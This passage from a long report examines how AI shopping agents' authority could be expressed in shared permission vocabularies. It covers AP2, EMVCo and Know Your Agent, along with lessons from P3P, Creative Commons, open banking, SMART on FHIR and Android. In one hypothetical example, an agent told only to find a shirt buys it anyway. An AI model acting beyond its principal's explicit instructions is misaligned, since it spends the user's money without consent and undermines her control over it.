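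Google and Mastercard have given both formats to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, so it can develop common standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it. He warns that separate protocols will represent consent and limits differently, which he calls "semantic fragmentation". He proposes a consistent model that companies can extend, rather than a closed list.

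EMVCo, which is owned by the major card networks and maintains the specifications for chip cards, wants to add a shared record of what consumers have authorised. Its draft framework for "Intent Services", published on 1 September 2026, would let companies involved in a payment register and look up these authorisations (EMVCo, 2026). A signed mandate can contain a monthly budget but not how much of it remains, so an agent that uses two wallets could overspend. A shared record could catch this. EMVCo is also considering recurring purchases and events after the sale, which might eventually include a cancelled hotel booking.

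EMVCo's draft describes data fields for registering intent and tracking its state. EMVCo hopes this will help companies interpret a consumer's wishes consistently, but they would still need to agree on what a term like "monthly" means. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt it yet.

The card networks' "Know Your Agent" effort also concerns identity. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would work toward common requirements for AI agents. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three parts: linking each agent to a responsible person or business, certifying its security and behaviour, and monitoring it afterwards. Ant's chief innovation officer hopes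 that an agent registered with one company won't have to register with the others, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Each company would still decide for itself which transactions to accept.

| Scheme | What is standardised | May issuers add terms? | Who governs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Message, and the meaning of ten limits | Yes, but software must reject terms it doesn't know | FIDO Alliance, after Google's donation | Version 0.2 (2026) |
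| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Message, and a short payment allowance | Not in the original allowance | OpenAI and Stripe | Launched September 2025 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identity, and whether the agent is browsing or paying | It has no terms for spending limits | Visa | Published October 2025 |
| Verifiable Intent | Message, and the meaning of limits on purchases and payments | Yes, with the same rule for unknown terms | Mastercard, with FIDO developing a standard | Draft 0.1 |
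| Intent Services | A shared record of what the consumer authorised | Not yet settled | EMVCo | Draft, September 2026 |
| Know Your Agent | Identity and certification | It doesn't cover users' limits | Ant International, Mastercard and Visa | Announced September 2026 |

With Know Your Agent, the card networks want to keep untrustworthy agents out, whereas AP2 tries to limit the damage that even an untrustworthy agent can do. A shop would probably want both, using the mandate to check that this customer wanted size 9 and certification to judge whether the agent's supplier will respond when something goes wrong.

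### Many formats, few purchases

AP2's designers warned that, without a common protocol, shops would have to pay for several incompatible systems. The number of systems has kept growing. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes five of the company's own specifications. Three were available on 14 April 2026 and two were unfinished. FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol* reports that the protocol has its own trust rating for agents. Nilson Report's *Know Your Agent Pay Protocol Consortium* covers another effort to tie agents to the people they represent. With the schemes from Google, OpenAI with Stripe, Visa, and Mastercard, that makes at least seven, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

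Some of these work together. For example, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles communication between an agent and a shop, can carry AP2 mandates. But according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, it does so only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for them, so two companies could both adopt UCP and still trade without a mandate. The published figures for commerce protocols, such as Forter's finding that 20% of agent orders in late November went through one, don't show how many of those orders included a signed grant.

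Adoption looks larger when measured by how many people have access to agent payments than by how many payments have been made. *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays*, in American Banker, reports that Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its American cardholders by 28 November 2025. *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, also in American Banker, reports that American Express had completed only "thousands" of agent payments, in tests with its partners. The AP2 documentation offers sample agents that imitate payment companies, and predicts that mandates will become critical "in the near future". It also explains that Google's own agentic checkout feature buys directly on a shop's website.

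Consumers are also more willing to let agents search for products than pay for them. A survey in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. Precise limits might reassure some of those who wouldn't, but the survey doesn't show how many, because people may simply prefer to choose what they buy.

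The figures so far show that companies can publish formats much faster than they can agree on one. Shops have little reason to support seven formats for so few orders, and users have little reason to sign mandates that few shops read. One format could still spread quickly if a company with many users required it.

### Who pays for the shirt?

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, makes a different criticism of payment records. In its example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent's supplier records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

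The shop in this example relied on an old login permission that allowed purchases, and the agent's supplier hadn't passed on the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes that the supplier turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, and have the user approve them before the agent starts. For the shirt, these might be "search for 15 minutes", "no purchase" and "no passing on the power to buy". Every company would check the limits before acting, and each record would refer to the same user, agent and task.

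AP2 would have stopped this purchase if the shop had required the protocol. A shop that follows AP2 must receive a checkout mandate before it completes an order, and this user never signed one. She wouldn't need a "no purchase" term, because an agent without a mandate has no authority to buy. The example is mainly a reason to get shops to ask for mandates. Most shops that agents visit through ordinary web pages don't ask for them.

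The criticism is stronger when a mandate exists. Suppose the user asks for a blue shirt, the agent drafts a mandate that allows any colour, and she approves it without noticing. The agent then buys a red one. Every signature is valid, and the records show what each company received. They also show that she approved the wrong terms, which may count against her even though the agent made the mistake. AP2 describes the records as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", and leaves others to handle disputes.

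American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit-card charges to 50 dollars. But a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Courts haven't settled how this applies to software, but a user who has connected her card to a shopping agent may well have given it apparent authority to shop. A signed mandate would make the limits of that authority much clearer, but it would also make her purchases harder to return.

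A payment company can settle who bears a loss by promising to cover it. American Express offers "Agent Purchase Protection" for purchases by registered agents. This is easier for American Express than for most companies because it often issues the card, runs the network and deals with the shop itself, so it doesn't have to negotiate with several banks over each loss. Members of a larger network would have to agree on a rule, such as making the agent's supplier pay when the draft differs from the recorded request. Standard terms would make such a rule easier to apply, because the network could compare "blue" in the request with the colour field in the mandate.

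### What websites permit

A mandate records what a user allows, but a website may have its own rules about agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon at users' request. The users' permission didn't settle whether Amazon had to allow the agent. An agent needs permission from both the user and the website, so websites also need a way to state their terms.

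Since 1994, website owners have used a file called `robots.txt`, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors may or may not open. The file covers visits, not what a company does with the pages afterwards. A publisher may be happy for a search engine to index an article but not for an AI company to train a model on it, yet the same program may collect the article for both purposes.

In January 2025, the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to write a shared vocabulary for such uses. A website can attach its preferences to a page or add them to `robots.txt`. A simple version in the style of the group's drafts might read:

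```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

This allows every visitor to open every page, permits use in search, and states a preference against use in training AI models. A website can also leave out a category to express no preference about it. The preferences don't create new legal rights, and the file can't stop a company that ignores it.

The group has struggled to agree on the categories, and it missed its first deadline of August 2025. In early drafts, training generative AI fell within AI training, which fell within a broader category of automated use. A website that refused a category also refused the narrower ones within it, unless it stated otherwise. That gave software an agreed ordering of permissions, which most delegation schemes lack. By the autumn of 2025, the editors had cut the list to two categories: search, and the production of large general-purpose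 models.

The hardest case was AI that reads a page to answer a question. Many publishers wanted a separate category for this, because a reader who gets the answer from an AI summary may never visit the site. Search companies objected that search engines have used AI for years to understand questions and rank pages, so a rule against AI could accidentally remove a site from ordinary search. Without a separate category, publishers must accept or refuse search and AI summaries together. Adding one would let them allow search but refuse summaries, but only if search companies were able and willing to separate the two.

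Other groups released their own terms without waiting for the IETF. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced three categories of use: search, AI input and AI training. "AI input" covers pages that a model reads while answering, and "search" excludes AI summaries. Cloudflare added these terms to the files it manages for 3.8 million domains. The default settings allow search, refuse training and leave AI input unspecified. In the same month, a group that included Reddit, Yahoo and Medium launched Really Simple Licensing, which also lets site owners ask for payment.

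A website can therefore use Cloudflare's terms to refuse AI summaries while allowing ordinary search, which it can't do with the IETF group's two categories from 2025. The word "search" may also cover different uses in different vocabularies. A search company could translate one vocabulary into another, but it would have to guess the publisher's wishes wherever one makes a distinction that the other lacks.

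Programs that read `robots.txt` generally skip lines they don't recognise, whereas AP2 software has to refuse unknown limits. Skipping lets a website add a new term without locking out older programs, but a new refusal has no effect on programs that don't know the term. AP2's stricter rule avoids this problem but loses some sales. That makes sense if one wrong payment does more harm than one unwanted reading of a page, though publishers may not agree that it does.

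These categories describe uses of text, but an agent that reschedules a hotel booking mostly needs to know which *actions* the site allows. A proposed file called `agent-permissions.json` would let a website list the interactions it permits, such as reading part of a page or clicking a button, and direct agents to any API it offers. A hotel could allow agents to check prices but ask them to leave cancellations to people. Each file would still describe only that hotel's own pages, so an agent that learned what one hotel's "cancel" button does wouldn't know what another hotel's does.

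### Is there a closed vocabulary outside payments?

No scheme built for AI agents yet gives strangers a closed vocabulary for authority outside payments. The design of Ratify, a small scheme for agents' credentials, comes fairly close. Its first version has three families of limits, which cover where an agent may act, when it may act, and which version of its software it must be running. The designers deliberately kept the list short, choosing the limits that all their early integrations needed. As in AP2, software must reject any type of limit it doesn't recognize. But Ratify leaves everything else to custom permissions, so a hotel would still have to ask what an agent may do.

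The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, has four standard hints about each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating the same request is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. An agent's developer could use the second hint to require a person's approval before any deletion. The hints don't describe anyone's authority, however, and under the protocol, developers should not trust hints from unknown suppliers.

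Health care has a much fuller list, which engineers designed for apps before AI agents became common. Under a standard called SMART on FHIR, `patient/Observation.rs` lets software read and search one patient's test results and measurements, and `patient/Appointment.c` lets it create an appointment. The types of record come from a shared catalogue, so a term means much the same thing at different hospitals. A patient's AI agent could use these terms as any other app does. They don't cover whether the agent may accept a cancellation fee or give up an earlier appointment to get a better one. Each hospital also still decides which software its server admits.

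## What happened where permission vocabularies were fixed before?

Strangers in several fields, including health care, already used standard lists of permissions before AI agents became common. Four lists from outside health care also have a long enough history to learn from: P3P, a vocabulary for websites' privacy policies; the Creative Commons copyright licences; the roles and permissions of European open banking; and the permissions that Android apps request.

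### P3P: false statements that browsers accepted

Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, cites an estimate that someone who once a year read the privacy policy of every website she visited would spend 244 hours doing so. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, wanted browsers to read the policies for people. In 2002, after five years of work, it published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P).

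A P3P policy describes each set of data using 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six categories of recipient and five rules on how long the site keeps it. Shorter lists cover people's access to their data, disputes and remedies, for a total of 53 terms. Websites could also define extra terms. The working group found it hard to agree on the list. Cranor, who helped to develop P3P, counted about three dozen proposed ways to describe who receives the data, such as parent companies or partners with similar policies. The group settled on six. When Cranor later built tools to show the policies to users, three categories turned out to be enough.

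P3P also had compact policies for cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. These policies consisted of short codes, such as NAV for the pages someone visits and TEL for telemarketing. By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or with one that didn't meet the browser's privacy criteria. Many advertising networks adopted P3P as a result, and so did about a third of the most popular websites.

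In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Their software looked for codes that weren't on the list, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other, such as TEL on a site that claimed to hold no phone numbers. It found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Many of these sites shared a domain, and the rate falls to 24% if each domain counts roughly once.

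Some of the errors were innocent, such as OPT for OTP, but others are hard to explain that way. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code AMZN, and in 2009 Facebook's was HONK. Internet Explorer accepted such policies because it checked only for combinations of codes that it treated as bad. It ignored unrecognized codes and didn't check for required ones. It could therefore block cookies from a site that disclosed using personal data without offering a choice, yet accept them from a site that sent HONK. About 98% of the faulty policies passed Internet Explorer's check.

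Website owners also copied policies from each other. Microsoft's support pages recommended an invalid policy to get round a technical problem, and Leon and colleagues found it on 2,756 sites. A blog recommended another, which contained no detectable error, and 4,360 sites used it. The researchers checked 30 of the sites using the blog's policy by hand. They could find no readable privacy policy on half of them, and all ten policies that mentioned cookies conflicted with the codes. If every copy of the blog's policy was false, nearly half of the sites in the study had a wrong policy, though that is a rough guess from a small sample.

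Nobody else appears to have punished false statements either. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, had approved 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 134 of those sites had errors in their compact policies. TRUSTe said its routine review didn't include checking P3P. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but Cranor found no public enforcement action based on one as of June 2012.

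Some customers sued Amazon, but a judge dismissed the case in 2011, mainly because they hadn't alleged any harm. *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs* points out that the court never decided whether misleading a browser counts as misleading its user, or whether code meant for a machine can contain a promise. The plaintiffs tried again, and GeekWire reports that the case ended in a settlement. *Google Wins Cookie Privacy Lawsuit* describes a 2013 decision that dismissed similar claims against Google. An appeals court later revived some of those claims.

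The compact form could also make honest websites look worse than they were, because it couldn't link a type of data to a purpose. A site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself had to declare that it collected both and that it shared data, without being able to say which. Cranor thinks an accurate policy would probably have got Facebook's cookies blocked. So the short vocabulary gave some companies a reason to lie, although Cranor considers the lack of incentives to adopt P3P properly a bigger problem than the vocabulary.

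P3P's designers anticipated part of the problem. In 2002, Ben Wright proposed adding an extra code to a compact policy to disclaim the rest of it. Cranor (2002) objected that, under the specification, unknown codes don't change what a policy means, so the website would still be making its other statements. Ignoring unknown codes is a sensible rule for interpreting a policy, but software also needs a rule for rejecting a policy that contains only unknown codes. Microsoft eventually let Internet Explorer 10 and later block the false policies, but only if the user turned on an option (Lawrence, 2013, *Strict P3P Validation*).

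The P3P working group closed in 2006 because too few companies took part. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) was a draft of an improved version, which the W3C left unfinished and formally retired in 2018. Microsoft had already removed P3P from its browsers in Windows 10.

A P3P policy described what a website did with data, but the browser couldn't check whether the description was true. Most of a hotel grant is easier to check, since the hotel's software can compare a price of 380 euros with a limit of 400. But some terms for AI agents would have the same problem as P3P's. If a supplier stated that its agent deletes card details after each purchase, a hotel could read the statement but couldn't tell whether it was true.

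### Creative Commons: six licences and the ones it withdrew

Copyright normally requires people to ask before they copy or adapt someone's work. In December 2002, the non-profit organisation Creative Commons published a set of licences that let authors give permission to everyone in advance. They combine four conditions:

- **BY:** credit the author.
- **NC:** no commercial use.
- **ND:** no adaptations.
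- **SA:** share any adaptation under the same licence.

The sensible combinations of Creative Commons' conditions made 11 licences. But 97% or 98% of authors chose to require credit, so in 2004 it made that condition compulsory and cut the list to six. Authors can still write their own licences, but they can't call them Creative Commons licences.

Creative Commons counted more than 1.4 billion works under its licences in 2017. Websites such as Flickr and Wikipedia contributed many of them by building the licences into their upload pages. The count measures how often authors used the licences, but not how often other people understood and followed them.

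Creative Commons also withdrew some special licences. One gave free use only to people in developing countries, and others allowed people to sample a work but restricted copying the whole. Few authors wanted these licences, and some didn't allow worldwide sharing even for non-commercial purposes. The organisation retired the first of them in 2007 and the last sampling licences in 2011. It couldn't cancel permissions that authors had already given, so a stranger may still encounter a retired licence. Permission terms for AI agents would be easier to retire, because once a grant expires, on 10 March for example, there is soon no need to read it.

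Even with only six licences, works under different licences can't always be combined. A teacher can't adapt a BY-SA photograph and a BY-NC-SA text into a single new work and share it, because the first licence requires the result to allow commercial use and the second forbids it. Of the 15 possible pairs of different licences, nine include an ND licence, which doesn't allow her to share an adaptation. BY-SA also conflicts with BY-NC and BY-NC-SA, which leaves only four pairs that she can combine.

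Wikipedia had a similar problem with the outside licence it began under, the GNU Free Documentation License. Its editors couldn't freely exchange text with projects that used BY-SA. Solving this took a special revision of the old licence in 2008 and a vote of Wikipedia's contributors in 2009. An AI agent that combines standard permissions from two people may also find that they conflict.

Courts have also had to interpret "non-commercial". In 2014, a court in Cologne decided that a German public broadcaster had broken an NC licence by using a photograph on its website, but a higher court interpreted the term differently later that year. In 2018, an American appeals court held that schools could pay FedEx Office to copy NC teaching materials, because FedEx was acting for the schools. A ruling on a standard form is more useful than one on an author's homemade licence, because it helps everyone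 whose work or copying falls under the same wording.

Open-source software has a more open list of licences. Anyone may submit a new licence to the Open Source Initiative, which checks it against a common definition. Companies and projects submitted so many that the organisation set up a committee on "licence proliferation", which in 2006 tried to steer people toward a small group of popular licences. The organisation has now approved more than 100. SPDX, a catalogue that gives each software licence a standard short name, lists more than 600, including many that the organisation hasn't approved.

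Some popular licences conflict. The Free Software Foundation, for example, considers the Apache 2.0 licence incompatible with version 2 of its own General Public License. Large companies use scanning software and lawyers to keep track of such problems. Open-source software has nevertheless become part of almost every computer system, and most projects choose from a handful of familiar licences. An open list of licences creates work for outsiders, but it didn't stop open-source software from succeeding. Custom grants for AI agents might settle into a similar pattern, with a few popular terms and many that hardly anyone uses.

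### Open banking: four roles and about twenty permissions

A European Union law, PSD2, lets people use outside firms to read their payment accounts or make payments from them. Under technical rules that took effect in September 2019, a firm identifies itself to a bank with a digital certificate. The certificate names the regulator that authorised the firm and lists which of four roles the firm has: providing accounts, starting payments, reading account information, and issuing payment cards linked to accounts at another provider.

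If a budgeting app has only the role of reading account information, the bank's software can refuse any payment it tries to make. The regulator decides which roles a firm may hold, so a firm can't give itself another one. The bank can't demand a contract before it deals with an authorised firm. The certificate can go out of date if the regulator withdraws the firm's authorisation, so a careful bank also checks a register.

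A role shows what kind of firm is calling but not what this customer has allowed. For that, the British open-banking standard has a list of about twenty data permissions. A lender that wants to check someone's income might request:

```
ReadAccountsBasic
ReadTransactionsBasic
ReadTransactionsCredits
transactions    1 January to 31 March
```

The third line limits the request to money coming in. "Basic" leaves out details that may identify other people, such as a friend who sent a birthday present. The lender would need the "Detail" version to see them.

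The list doesn't cover every permission a customer might want to give. She can't limit the lender to her salary, so it would also see benefit payments and the amount of the birthday present. She also can't use these permissions to ask the bank only whether she earned at least 2,000 pounds each month, although an outside firm could work this out and pass on only the answer. PSD2 covers only payment accounts, which leaves out most mortgages, pensions and investments. The four roles are the same throughout the EU, but different groups of banks developed different technical standards, so an authorised firm may have to adapt its software to several.

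The British designers later added terms for repeated payments of varying amounts. A customer can set a maximum for each payment and for each period, and an end date. She also specifies whether a "month" follows the calendar or starts on the day she gave consent. AP2's designers could use this distinction to clarify their "monthly" limit. From 2022, Britain's largest banks had to support these payments between a customer's own accounts. The terms could already describe other uses, such as paying a gas bill, but those uses depended on further agreements.

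Open banking in Britain grew from about a million users in early 2020 to more than 15 million by July 2025. The permission list probably made this growth easier, but the competition authority had also ordered the nine largest banks to build the necessary systems. Without that order, very few banks might have supported the list, however good it was.

### SMART on FHIR: why version 2 made the terms finer

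SMART on FHIR is the standard that lets health apps request permissions such as `patient/Observation.rs`. HL7, an organisation that develops standards for health data, publishes it. A permission has up to four parts:

| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | `patient/` | One patient's records (`user/` covers everything the user may see, and `system/` is for software that works without a user present) |
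| Type of record | `Observation` | Measurements, test results, survey answers and similar facts |
| Actions | `.rs` | Read and search |
| Filter | `?category=laboratory` | Laboratory results only |

HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* defined only two actions, `read` and `write`, and no filters. It justified broad access by citing common practice at the time. But an app that tracked a patient's blood pressure had to request all the patient's observations, which could include answers to questions about alcohol or housing. To add a reading, the app also had to request permission to change and delete records.

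A draft of version 2, in HL7's *SMART App Launch*, splits the actions into create, read, update, delete and search. An app can now ask for `patient/Observation.c` and add a measurement without being able to read or delete anything. But `.c` lets the app add any kind of observation, not just blood pressure, unless one of the draft's new filters narrows it.

HL7 gave the old permissions exact translations, so `read` becomes `.rs` and `write` becomes `.cud`. The letters must also appear in a fixed order, and a server may reject a request such as `.dus`. This prevents a program from picking out the letters that match the new codes in the old word `read`, finding an R and a D, and giving the app permission to delete.

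The filters use the same syntax as a search of the records, so developers could have written almost any condition with them. HL7 kept that syntax but made `category`, the most useful filter, the only one servers had to support. It labelled several of the more complicated options experimental.

The American list is more specific. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires certified record systems to support permissions for 24 types of record, plus eight filtered permissions, such as those for vital signs and laboratory results. A hospital's system may add its own filtered permissions but must not duplicate the listed ones. This rule would help with the `spend_cap` problem, in which two companies use different names for the same limit, but it can't prevent two hospitals from inventing different names for something that isn't on the list.

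All 32 required permissions are for reading and searching, not changing records, and appointments aren't among the 24 types. A patient's AI agent could therefore count on reading her test results at any certified system, but it would have to find out whether each hospital let it book a visit. Permissions to read seem to have been easier to list than permissions to act.

The duty to support these terms comes from ONC, the American government office that regulates health software. Its *§170.315(g)(10) Standardized API for patient and population services* requires certified systems to give access in the way the adopted standard specifies. ONC adopted version 2 from 1 January 2026, according to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*. ONC also got a detail of the rule wrong. HL7 notes that the rule mentions a category of observations called "Clinical Test", which doesn't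 exist in the American guide.

Certification shows what a system can do, but not how often patients use the finer permissions or whether apps now ask for less. HL7 warns that people often accept everything if the screen has a "select all" button. *SMART Permission Tickets*, an unofficial draft, reuses the same permission terms as limits inside a portable credential, so a hospital could handle the new format without learning a new vocabulary.

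### Android: 134 permissions that few people read

Android phones use a list of permissions to control what apps can do. An app without `SEND_SMS`, for example, can't send text messages. Version 2.2 of Android had 134 permissions. Just before installing an app, the phone showed the user the permissions the app requested, and she had to accept them all or cancel.

Most people had trouble reading Android's permission list, although phones could process it easily. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online, and interviewed 25 others and watched them install an app. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions during an installation. Of those interviewed, 42% didn't know that the screen listed permissions.

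The survey also asked each person three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as right only if the person chose every correct option and no wrong ones. By this strict standard, people got 21% of the questions right on average, and only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions (about 3%) got them all right. About half of the answers included at least one correct option.

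Many people seem to have relied on the large headings rather than the permissions beneath them. Android put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". When asked what the permission allowed, 30 people chose making calls, and 27 chose charging purchases to a credit card.

People also struggled to work out what an app couldn't do. Felt and colleagues asked 21 people about apps they had that couldn't send text messages, and 11 thought the apps could. One of the 11 had some experience writing Android apps but didn't know whether texting needed a separate permission. To be sure that an app can't do something, a user has to know what other permissions exist, and nobody remembers all 134. Felt and colleagues therefore recommended a list short enough to look up and remember, with warnings about risks rather than technical resources.

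The study still found the permissions somewhat useful. Five of the 25 people could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of them. A few careful readers can also warn everyone else in their reviews. This works because a permission means the same thing in every app, so people who read a warning about one app also learn something about the next.

Developers misunderstood the list too. In 2011, Felt and other colleagues tested 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need, often because the documentation was poor. From 2015, Android asked for the most sensitive permissions when an app first tried to use them. This gave users more context but didn't solve every problem. In a study published the same year, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues followed 36 Android users and asked them about the data their apps had accessed. At least 80% would have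 blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third.

Google later had more success by putting pressure on developers. In 2019, Sai Teja Peddinti and colleagues described a system that warned developers when their app asked for a permission that few similar apps requested. Of the warned apps, 59% dropped permissions. Software can make this comparison easily because all the apps use the same names for permissions. Google also threatened to remove apps from its store if they used text messages or call records without an approved reason, and reported in 2020 that 98% fewer apps had access to that data.

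A fixed list of permissions doesn't stop every misuse. Joel Reardon and colleagues tested about 88,000 apps in 2019 and found some that obtained data without the required permission, for example by reading a location stored in a photograph. An AI agent might likewise stay within its listed permissions and still learn or do something its principal never meant to allow.

### What could explain the different results?

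The table compares the five cases on the features that seem most likely to matter.

| Case | Number of terms | What happens after a false or excessive claim | Must others honour the terms? | Who can add terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | 53 | Almost nothing | No | W3C, and websites through extensions |
| Creative Commons | Four conditions, six licences | The author can sue for misuse | Yes, authors can't withdraw permission from people who follow the terms | Creative Commons |
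| Open banking | Four roles, plus about 20 data permissions in Britain | The bank refuses, and the regulator can withdraw authorisation | Yes, for payment accounts | Lawmakers, and standards bodies for data permissions |
| SMART on FHIR | 32 required in the United States | The server refuses | Yes, in certified systems | HL7, and record systems if they don't duplicate listed terms |
| Android | 134 in version 2.2 | The phone blocks what the app has no permission for, and Google can remove the app | The phone must, but users can refuse the app | Google, and developers for access to their own apps |

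P3P failed with 53 terms, while phones enforced 134 well enough, so the number of terms doesn't explain much by itself. Length mattered more when ordinary people had to read the list, as they did on Android. A vocabulary for AI agents may therefore need two sizes, because shops' software could handle hundreds of terms but the traveller who approves a grant could probably deal with only a few at a time.

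It seems to matter more whether a term controls something or only describes it. A bank can withhold transactions that the customer hasn't agreed to share, and a phone can block an app from sending a text. An Internet Explorer user had to trust a website's description of its own behaviour. The IETF's AI preferences have the same weakness.

Refusing by default gave people a reason to use several of these vocabularies. People need a licence to copy most works, apps need a permission to read contacts, and websites needed a compact policy to keep their third-party cookies. But this also gives people a reason to make false claims. Internet Explorer gave websites a large reward for having a policy and hardly checked whether it was real. If hotels begin to require grants from AI agents but check only that a grant is present, they could get false grants too.

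A duty to honour the terms probably helped in banking and health care, where a bank or hospital may have little to gain from giving data to a competitor's app. Creative Commons grew without forcing anyone to adopt its licences, because authors could give permission by themselves. A hotel booking needs the hotel's cooperation, but the hotel wants the guest's money, so it may need less compulsion than a bank.

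The cases don't settle whether the list should be closed. P3P allowed extensions, but its main trouble came from websites that sent nonsense to software that didn't check it. The closest comparison is between Creative Commons and open-source licences. Creative Commons' closed list limited the number of conflicts between licences, but open source flourished even though its open list grew to hundreds of licences. Nobody tried both kinds of list on the same works, though, and companies write software licences partly to deal with patents and commercial rivalry, which matter much less to someone who publishes holiday photographs.

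The effect of enforcement is also hard to separate from that of other factors. Open banking and SMART on FHIR had fairly clear terms, software that enforced them, and governments that required their use. P3P had weak enforcement and lost the interest of the companies that were supposed to adopt it. We can't tell from five cases which of these differences decided the result, particularly since the comparison omits vocabularies that left no record.

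SMART on FHIR now offers a better test. American record systems moved to the finer permissions around January 2026, so researchers could compare what the same apps requested, how often patients refused, and how many connections failed before and after the change. If apps kept requesting every observation when they needed only blood pressure, the finer permissions would have added work for hospitals without helping patients much.

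## Who should write the list, and how should it change?

HL7 wrote the permission terms for health apps, and a US government office then required certified record systems to support them. Google and the card networks wrote most of the terms for shopping agents, and outsiders can add more. But if everyone gains from using the same terms, people might settle on them without anyone being in charge.

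### Would people agree on terms unaided?

A *network effect* occurs when something becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as telephones and languages do. A traveller whose grant uses popular terms will find more hotels that can read it, and each traveller who chooses those terms gives the next one more reason to do the same. By this argument, an official list is unnecessary and might fix the vocabulary before people know which terms they need.

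Merrill and Smith accept part of this. A company that issues shares wants strangers to buy them, so it chooses a standard kind of share without being forced to. But a family that wants to keep a farm among its own members cares less about resale, and may invent an unusual right if the law allows it. As in the watch example, one such right can make everyone's property harder to check, which Merrill and Smith call "network confusion". The possibility that a few people will deviate is enough to cause it, so it can persist no matter how many people conform.

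They point out that in England and Wales it can be a crime to deface currency but not to destroy it. A destroyed banknote can't mislead anyone. Giving CANCEL-BOOKING a private meaning would be like defacing a note, because the term would stay in use and could mislead people who know only its standard meaning.

Travellers have good reason to use popular terms, because hotels can refuse grants they don't understand. An agent's supplier may have more to gain from defining those terms privately, especially if its definition quietly gives the agent wider powers. So popular terms could probably emerge without an official author, but someone would still have to protect their meanings.

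### Legislatures, courts and published texts

Merrill and Smith prefer legislatures to courts as the source of new property forms, mostly because outsiders can learn about a statute more easily. A statute sets out a rule in one text, while lawyers may have to piece together a judge-made rule from several opinions. A statute applies throughout the legislature's territory, but a lower court's decision may bind only one district. Legislators can also settle at once who may hold a new right, how long it lasts and what happens if someone violates it. A court decides only the dispute in front of it, so courts could take decades to answer all these questions.

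Statutes are also more stable because they are harder to change, and they usually apply only to the future. Legislators can compensate people who lose from a change. For example, American widows once had a right called dower, which gave them the use of a third of their husband's land for life. When legislatures abolished it, they typically gave the surviving husband or wife a share of the estate outright, an exchange that a court could hardly have arranged.

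Most of these advantages come from publishing one dated text, which a standards body such as HL7 can also do. They are reasons not to build a permission vocabulary out of court decisions, but they don't favor a parliament over a standards body. Unlike a standards body, a parliament can bind people who never joined the standard. It could decide, for example, that a hotel that relies on a listed term in good faith doesn't bear the loss if the agent disobeyed its principal.

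Legislatures can be slow, and organised interests can capture them. Merrill and Smith think these dangers are smaller in property law than elsewhere. American states adopted condominium laws quickly once people wanted them, and such a law brings no profit until someone builds and sells the flats. Courts are open to pressure too. Tennessee's courts recognised a right to control the commercial use of a celebrity's image after Elvis Presley's estate and various celebrities had fought for it.

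This reassurance is weaker for AI agents. Requiring a term can favour a company, even if adding an optional one to the list may not. If every shopping grant had to include proof from one brand of secure chip, whoever wrote that rule would have chosen which agents could shop.

### Forms that began as customs

A closed list can also be too short. Chang and Smith (2015) argue in *The Numerus Clausus Principle* that this is a particular risk in countries with civil codes, which start with fewer forms than English or American law and have less flexible trusts. South Korea in 1958 and Taiwan in 2009 let customary law create property forms alongside statutes. Chang and Smith call custom a safety valve because it lets a useful form into the system before legislators act.

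Their main example dates from the 1950s, when people in Taiwan began putting up many buildings without permits. Owners couldn't register these buildings, and under the civil code they couldn't transfer ownership without registration, but they sold them anyway. Taiwan's Supreme Court held that the seller kept ownership, while the buyer acquired a "right of de facto disposal", which isn't in the code. At the end of 2013, the authorities had reports of about 590,000 illegal constructions awaiting demolition, though some were only extensions.

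Chang and Smith argue that the court accepted this right mainly because strangers could easily check it. A locked door helps to show who possesses a building. The tax office also listed the illegal buildings and issued certificates, so its records could serve in place of the missing land register. Their explanation is plausible, but the judges may instead have been unwilling to leave so many buyers with nothing, and one case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

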